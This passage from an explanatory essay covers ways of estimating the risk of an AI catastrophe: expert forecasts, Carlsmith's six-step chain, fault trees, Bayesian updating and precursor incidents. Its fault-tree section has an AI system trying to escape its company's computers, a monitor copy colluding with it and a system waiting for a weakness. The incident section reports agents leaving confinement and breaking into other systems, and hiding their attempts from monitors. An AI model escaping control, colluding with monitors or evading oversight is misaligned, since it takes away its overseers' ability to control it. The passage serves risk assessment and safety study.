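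The two sides were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing. Part of their disagreement is therefore about when AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, which affects the shape of the hazard path. Evidence from the next few years could settle some of that. But many of their differences came from general views about how the world works, and more discussion of AI is unlikely to change those views.

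Even someone who sided with one group would remain very uncertain. Across all the questions on the newer panel, Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Another is to derive the probability from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because physics connects the many small impacts on record to the rare large ones, but nobody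 has such a theory of how AI will develop and how governments will handle it.

That leaves personal judgement, which only the forecaster's track record can support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could help, because ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerated estimates of small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

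Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters agree on 99 percent of the events. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If each event had a true probability of 0.1 percent, about 450 of them would typically be enough to favour a forecaster who said 0.1 percent over one who said 1 percent by 20 to 1. Such a test could therefore detect exaggeration in principle, but the practical objection remains because nobody has hundreds of settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe.

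Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages high estimates. This last point doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would answer zero.

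They argue for ignoring the numbers partly on political principle. Restricting AI development would limit people's freedom, and they think a government must be able to justify that with reasons the public can examine. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they do not object to forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable and are useful alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. Hickman works for Metaculus, which has a stake in the question. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't require a record of similar events. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign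 probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular estimates have too little evidence behind them.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger objection. If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Unreliable estimates are a reason to doubt claims that the risk is low as well as claims that it is high.

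The unreliability of these estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. In Jones's model with the units corrected, large-scale safety spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. The tournament's experts put the risk above that level and its superforecasters put it far below, so the case for such spending depends on which group's estimate is used. The case for a small programme is less sensitive to the estimate. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction. If removing each percentage point of risk is worth $33 trillion to Americans, the programme is worth about $1 trillion to them on the experts' figure and $125 billion on the superforecasters', as long as its effects last until the danger comes. If the true risk is one in a million, the programme is worth only $33 million, less than it costs.

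Another reader pointed out that a government choosing a policy needs to know the risk with and without it, but most surveys ask only what will happen. Better forecasters wouldn't solve this problem, because their answers would still include whatever precautions they expect. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists expect early accidents to lead to protective rules before a larger catastrophe.

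Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without regulation and 2 percent with it, and is 90 percent sure that governments will regulate. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 3.8 percent. If governments decided from this estimate that regulation was unnecessary, the risk would be 20 percent by the forecaster's own reckoning.

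## Estimating the hazard from models, incidents and uneventful years

Analysts can break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results, instead of asking forecasters for a single number. They can also estimate the hazard from the years without a catastrophe and the smaller accidents during those years. Engineers use both methods for nuclear reactors, but there is much less evidence to use for AI.

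### A chain of six steps

The best-known chain for AI comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how power would help them succeed. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

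| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
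| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith made the argument public in April 2021, and in May 2022 he raised his total from 5.1 percent to more than 10 percent. Spread evenly over the years to 2070, 5.1 percent is a hazard of about 0.11 percent a year, and 10 percent is about 0.22 percent. The chain doesn't show how the hazard changes over time, because that would require a probability for each step by each date.

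A chain makes it easy to see how news should change the estimate. Someone who thinks that today's AI agents already satisfy the first two steps can set both to 100 percent, which raises the total from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. But small changes to several steps also compound. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a total of 12 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high values give totals of about 1 and 40 percent.

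The steps also depend on each other, so multiplying their conditional probabilities works only if the forecaster actually assumes, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and steps 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80 percent chance if it is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. Considered alone, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The true chance of all three is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26 percent. It is higher because once step 3 has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which makes steps 4 and 5 more likely.

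The number of steps can also distort the total. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, so longer chains tend to produce lower totals. Twelve steps at 90 percent each multiply to 28 percent, and 24 multiply to 8 percent. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps, which again gives about 5 percent, but he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions, so the agreement is not an independent check.

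A single chain also misses other routes to the same outcome. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, or in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power. If the omitted routes carried a separate 5 percent risk, the total would be about 10 percent.

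### A fault tree for losing control

When an accident could happen in several ways, engineers draw a fault tree. They start from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first large-scale use of fault trees as the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study also used event trees, which trace what could happen after an initial failure.

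*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains how to combine the probabilities of events in a fault tree. An AND gate needs all of its inputs to happen, so analysts multiply the probabilities, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. An OR gate needs only one input to happen, so they add the probabilities and subtract the overlap.

Suppose the top event is that a company loses control of a copy of its most capable AI system within a year. It can happen in two ways, with made-up probabilities:

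- The system tries to leave the company's computers (10 percent), the barriers around it fail (5 percent), and nobody notices in time to stop it (20 percent).
- Thieves steal a copy (1 percent), and it escapes their control (10 percent).

An AND gate joins the failures within each route, and an OR gate joins the two routes. The probability of the top event is

$$1-(1-0.10\times 0.05\times 0.20)(1-0.01\times 0.10)\approx 0.2\%.$$

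Each route is a minimal cut set, meaning that preventing any one of its failures blocks the whole route. The tree shows where safety work would help. If better monitoring halved the 20 percent, the total would fall by a quarter, but the risk from theft would stay the same.

An event tree continues from there to a catastrophe. If people fail to shut down 10 percent of escaped copies, and 5 percent of those cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, the hazard is 0.002 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Experiments could give the company a decent estimate of how often its monitors miss an escape attempt, but nobody has data for the final 5 percent.

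The company may also have been wrong to treat its safeguards as independent. If the monitor is another copy of the same AI, it might help the system escape, and the chance that nobody notices could be 80 percent instead of 20. Carlsmith observes that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to attempt what will probably fail, so a capable system might also wait until it finds a weakness. Suppose the barriers therefore fail in half of all attempts. The first route then carries a risk of 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4 percent, which is 40 times the original figure. Even if the system's caution cut the chance of an attempt from 10 percent to 1 percent, the risk would still be four times the original.

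*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Unlike a valve or a pump, an AI system might choose when to fail. It can also find ways to fail that its designers never listed, and engineers can't divide a neural network into components with known failure rates.

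### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the general approach of probabilistic risk assessment, a set of engineering methods, but drop the precise probabilities. Assessors search for hazards by reviewing a system's capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use, then trace how each might lead to harm. They place the likelihood of each scenario in a band that spans orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions.

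The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they widen quickly when analysts multiply them. One of the framework's formulas multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If assessors can only place each chance between 1 and 10 percent, the result lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as how often a chain of events begins, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm. If 20 criminal groups each attempt five AI-assisted attacks a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $50 million, the expected damage is $50 million a year. For an unrecoverable catastrophe, the hazard rate is the product of the first two terms.

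Experts supply most of the inputs as ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random values from them to find the spread of possible totals. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, which have a past record to start from. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up through society over time, so it would probably miss the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

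Bayesian networks can model failures that share a cause. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes them for deciding when an AI risk has become intolerable. In the fault tree above, a network could make the probability of an unnoticed escape depend on whether the monitor is a copy of the system it watches. New test results would then update every connected probability. The drawback is the number of inputs. If a failure depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, experts may have to estimate 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination.

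These methods are more useful for finding weak safeguards than for measuring the chance of extinction. A company can learn from a fault tree that its two main protections could fail together, even if every probability in the tree is wrong by a factor of ten. A government that wants to estimate the hazard rate needs those probabilities to be accurate, and it can check them only against experience.

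### Four years without a catastrophe

Since the release of ChatGPT, the world has gone about four years without an AI catastrophe. If the hazard λ is constant, the standard upper limit is the value at which T quiet years would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

After four years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the hazard is 0.75 a year, which means a 53 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Four uneventful years therefore rule out almost none of the estimates that people hold. It would take 300 such years to bring the limit down to 1 percent a year.

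Bayes' rule gives a fuller answer by combining the record with what someone believed beforehand. Suppose their initial beliefs about the hazard rate follow the exponential distribution that Sozou used, with an average of k. After T years without a catastrophe, the average falls to k/(1 + kT).

| Yearly hazard expected at the start | After 4 quiet years | After 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 4.5% |
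| 10% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 0.0996% | 0.098% |

People who expected disaster almost immediately should by now be much less worried. Someone who expected a hazard of 1 percent a year has hardly any reason to change their mind, and won't have much even after 20 uneventful years. Most of the expert forecasts in the previous section imply hazards well below 1 percent a year, so uneventful years can't settle the disagreement between them.

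Even these small updates assume a constant hazard. Suppose the hazard has doubled every year as AI has become more capable. If it was h in the first year, it was 8h in the fourth, and the total over the four years was 15h. Four years without a catastrophe limit only this total, to about 3. The hazard could then have been as high as 1.6 in the fourth year and could be 3.2 in the fifth, which means a 96 percent chance of catastrophe in that year.

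The four years count as less than two years of experience with the latest systems, because each year carried half the hazard of the next and so provides half as much evidence. As long as the hazard keeps doubling every year, the record will never count as more than two years of such experience, however long it becomes.

### When the hazard changes out of sight

A hidden hazard might also rise and fall. *Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2024) studies investors who can't observe the changing probability of an economic disaster. It finds that investors can rationally believe for years that the risk is high even when it is low. When a disaster strikes, investors also raise their estimate of the chance of another, which adds to the disaster's effect on asset prices.

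Suppose, as a simplified example, that the yearly hazard of a recoverable disaster is either 4 percent or 0.2 percent, and that each year there is a 5 percent chance it switches from one level to the other. Years without a disaster make the low level more likely, but this evidence gradually loses its value because the hazard may have switched since. However many such years pass, the probability that the hazard is high will not settle below about 41 percent.

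A single disaster raises the probability that the hazard is at the high level from 41 to 93 percent, because disasters are 20 times as common at that level. If no other disaster follows, the probability is still 61 percent after ten years and 48 percent after twenty. Even if the hazard dropped to the low level the day after the disaster, people following the evidence correctly could not know that it had.

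In the earlier example, the hazard stayed at one of two possible levels, so each quiet year made the higher level less likely. The hazard from AI is probably closer to the case where the hazard can switch, because each new generation of systems may raise or lower it.

### Survivor bias and the anthropic shadow

All inferences from survival are open to doubt because nobody can look back on their own extinction. People would see an unbroken record of survival whether the danger had been large or small. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that past frequencies therefore systematically understate the rate of disasters that can wipe out observers.

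In their example, applied to 1,000 planets, each planet has a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given period, and life survives an eruption only 10 percent of the time. Of the 500 planets with an eruption, 50 still have life afterwards, as do the 500 without one. Only 50 of the 550 planets with surviving observers, or 9 percent, had an eruption. The true rate is therefore 5.5 times the rate those observers see.

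Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The example uses a known eruption rate to predict what survivors will see, whereas real people have to estimate the rate from what they have seen. A long history of survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the bias.

Suppose observers find one eruption in 11 periods. The chance of exactly one eruption is 39 percent if the true rate is 1 in 11, but only 0.5 percent if the true rate is 50 percent, so the record favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Accounting for survival multiplies both figures by 10 percent, the chance that life survives one eruption. This leaves the ratio unchanged, so the observers should believe the frequency they see.

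Thomas compares this with a study of diet and heart disease. A researcher who seeks out ten healthy 100-year-olds learns little from learning that none has had a fatal heart attack, because anyone who had would not be in the study. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence about their diet. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity's survival like the first study, but Thomas argues that it is closer to the second. A Martian who had watched the Earth from safety would learn about the volcanoes from our survival, and we have the same evidence.

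Thomas's argument relies on treating the chance of an eruption like the chance of heads in a coin toss, even though an eruption can change how many observers there will ever be. He expects some philosophers to dispute this step, but the step seems reasonable, since people would otherwise have to know how a coin toss might affect the future population before they could estimate its odds.

The best-known use of the survival record concerns natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider a yearly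 rate above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible and one above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. The 1 in 870,000 mentioned earlier comes from the same calculation for the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test for survivor bias, in case our ancestors needed a long time to become able to study their own past. If that ability arose by chance in a single step, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived a high extinction rate by luck would have had to develop the ability quickly and would therefore look back on a short history. The limits fail only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake, because it treats our having become observers as background knowledge when it is part of the evidence.

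Both sides of this exchange agree that natural extinction is very unlikely in any given year. Carlsmith's original 5.1 percent implies an annual hazard more than 90 times as high as 1 in 87,000. But humanity's long survival is no reason to doubt his figure, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee safety from dangers our ancestors never faced.

The dispute about the anthropic shadow also has little practical effect on estimates for AI, because neither side's answer gives a government a useful limit on the hazard. If Thomas is right, four uneventful years imply a hazard of at most 0.75 a year, and if he is wrong, they don't limit the estimate at all.

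### Small incidents as precursors

Nuclear regulators had a similar problem, because meltdowns are too rare for them to estimate the rate by counting. They study precursors, which are smaller failures that could have led to a meltdown if something else had also gone wrong. For example, a plant that loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is out of order may be one failure away from damage to the reactor core. For each precursor, analysts use an event tree to estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage. They then add these chances across all incidents and divide by the years of reactor operation to estimate the accident rate.

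There are now AI incidents that could serve as precursors. In several cases in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, including by leaving the environments meant to confine them and breaking into other organisations' systems. Most arose in testing or training, and none came close to a catastrophe.

Incidents like these can show that a model is wrong. In the fault tree above, the company put the chance of an escape attempt that gets past the barriers at 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent a year. The chance of seeing such an attempt in four years would be about 2 percent. If one happened, the company should raise its estimates, even though it caught the system in time.

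Estimating a catastrophe rate from incidents requires a count of exposure, such as hours of use. Five incidents would be alarming in a thousand hours and reassuring in a billion. Developers know roughly how long their agents run, but a useful count would also separate agents by how capable they are, what they can access and how closely people watch them. Test environments complicate the count because developers often design them to provoke bad behaviour.

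It also requires a link between small events and large ones. Suppose agents cause five incidents that each do at least $1 million of damage in 100 million hours of work, and that they will work for a billion hours next year. If nothing else changes, they will cause about 50 such incidents. A $100 trillion loss, close to a year of world output, would be 100 million times as large as a $1 million one. If incidents become one third as common with each tenfold increase in damage, the chance of one that large next year is about 0.8 percent, but if they become one tenth as common, the chance is 0.00005 percent.

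The two answers differ by a factor of 15,000, and five incidents can't show which is right. Chance variation in a count of five makes the incident rate uncertain by a factor of only about seven. Even a curve that fits economic damage well might not extend to extinction, which could happen in a very different way from an expensive cyberattack.

Carlsmith's fifth step is a link of this kind, though it starts from much greater damage. He gives a 40 percent chance that misaligned AI which has already done over $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, goes on to disempower humanity. No AI incident has done damage on that scale, so the 40 percent is still a matter of judgement.

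A frightening incident may also lead to recalls, new laws and better barriers, which make another less likely. But the number of known incidents can also fall because systems are getting better at hiding them. Suppose one generation of agents makes 100 attempts to exceed its authority and people catch 90. The next generation makes 50 attempts and people catch 20. Known incidents have dropped by more than three quarters, while unnoticed attempts have tripled from 10 to 30. To interpret the count, regulators would need to know what share of attempts the monitors catch, which they could perhaps estimate by planting fake attempts.

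### What developers publish

AI companies usually describe the danger from their own models in words. In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between two system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The change is evidence that the risk rose, since the company has evidence that outsiders lack and some commercial reason to play the danger down. But without a numerical scale, readers can't tell whether the risk rose by half or a hundredfold.

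Published safety frameworks don't supply the missing scale. As Murray and colleagues point out, companies base their thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the risk it creates. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it should mean.

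A numerical score may not be a hazard rate either. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 leading models on how close they are to conditions in which people could lose control. The score is the product of several factors, including how capable a model is and how well it evades monitoring. It could help a company compare its models, but converting it into a yearly probability would require knowing how often models with a given score escape control.

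Readers can also mistake what a probability refers to. In *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, Herzog (2024) estimates what he calls the "normal" risks from AI at between 0.002 and 0.006 percent over a century. This estimate is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's much higher figure because it excludes existential risks, which Herzog considers too hard to quantify. He suggests prohibiting the applications that carry them.

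Enforcing a hazard ceiling of 1 percent a month wouldn't necessarily require precise estimates. A regulator only has to know whether a company's hazard exceeds the ceiling, so a wide range would be enough if all of it were below 1 percent. The assessors would have to define the catastrophe, state the period and include models that the company uses internally but hasn't released, and a rating of "low" for a single model does none of these things.

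Wide bands are less useful for limiting the total danger. Suppose assessors estimate that each of three companies has between a 0.1 and 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and all three comply with the ceiling. Over 18 months, the combined probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 5 to 42 percent.

Confirming the assessors' figures from experience would take too long. By the 3/T rule, showing that one company's hazard is below 1 percent a month would take 300 months (25 years) without a catastrophe, and the company would have replaced its AI models many times by then. Regulators could instead ask assessors to predict the smaller events in their risk models, such as how many agents will get past a barrier in the next quarter, and compare the predictions with what happens. Assessors who predicted badly would quickly lose credibility, while accurate predictions would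 justify some trust in an assessor's estimates for barriers and monitors, though not in the estimated chance that an escaped system goes on to cause a catastrophe.
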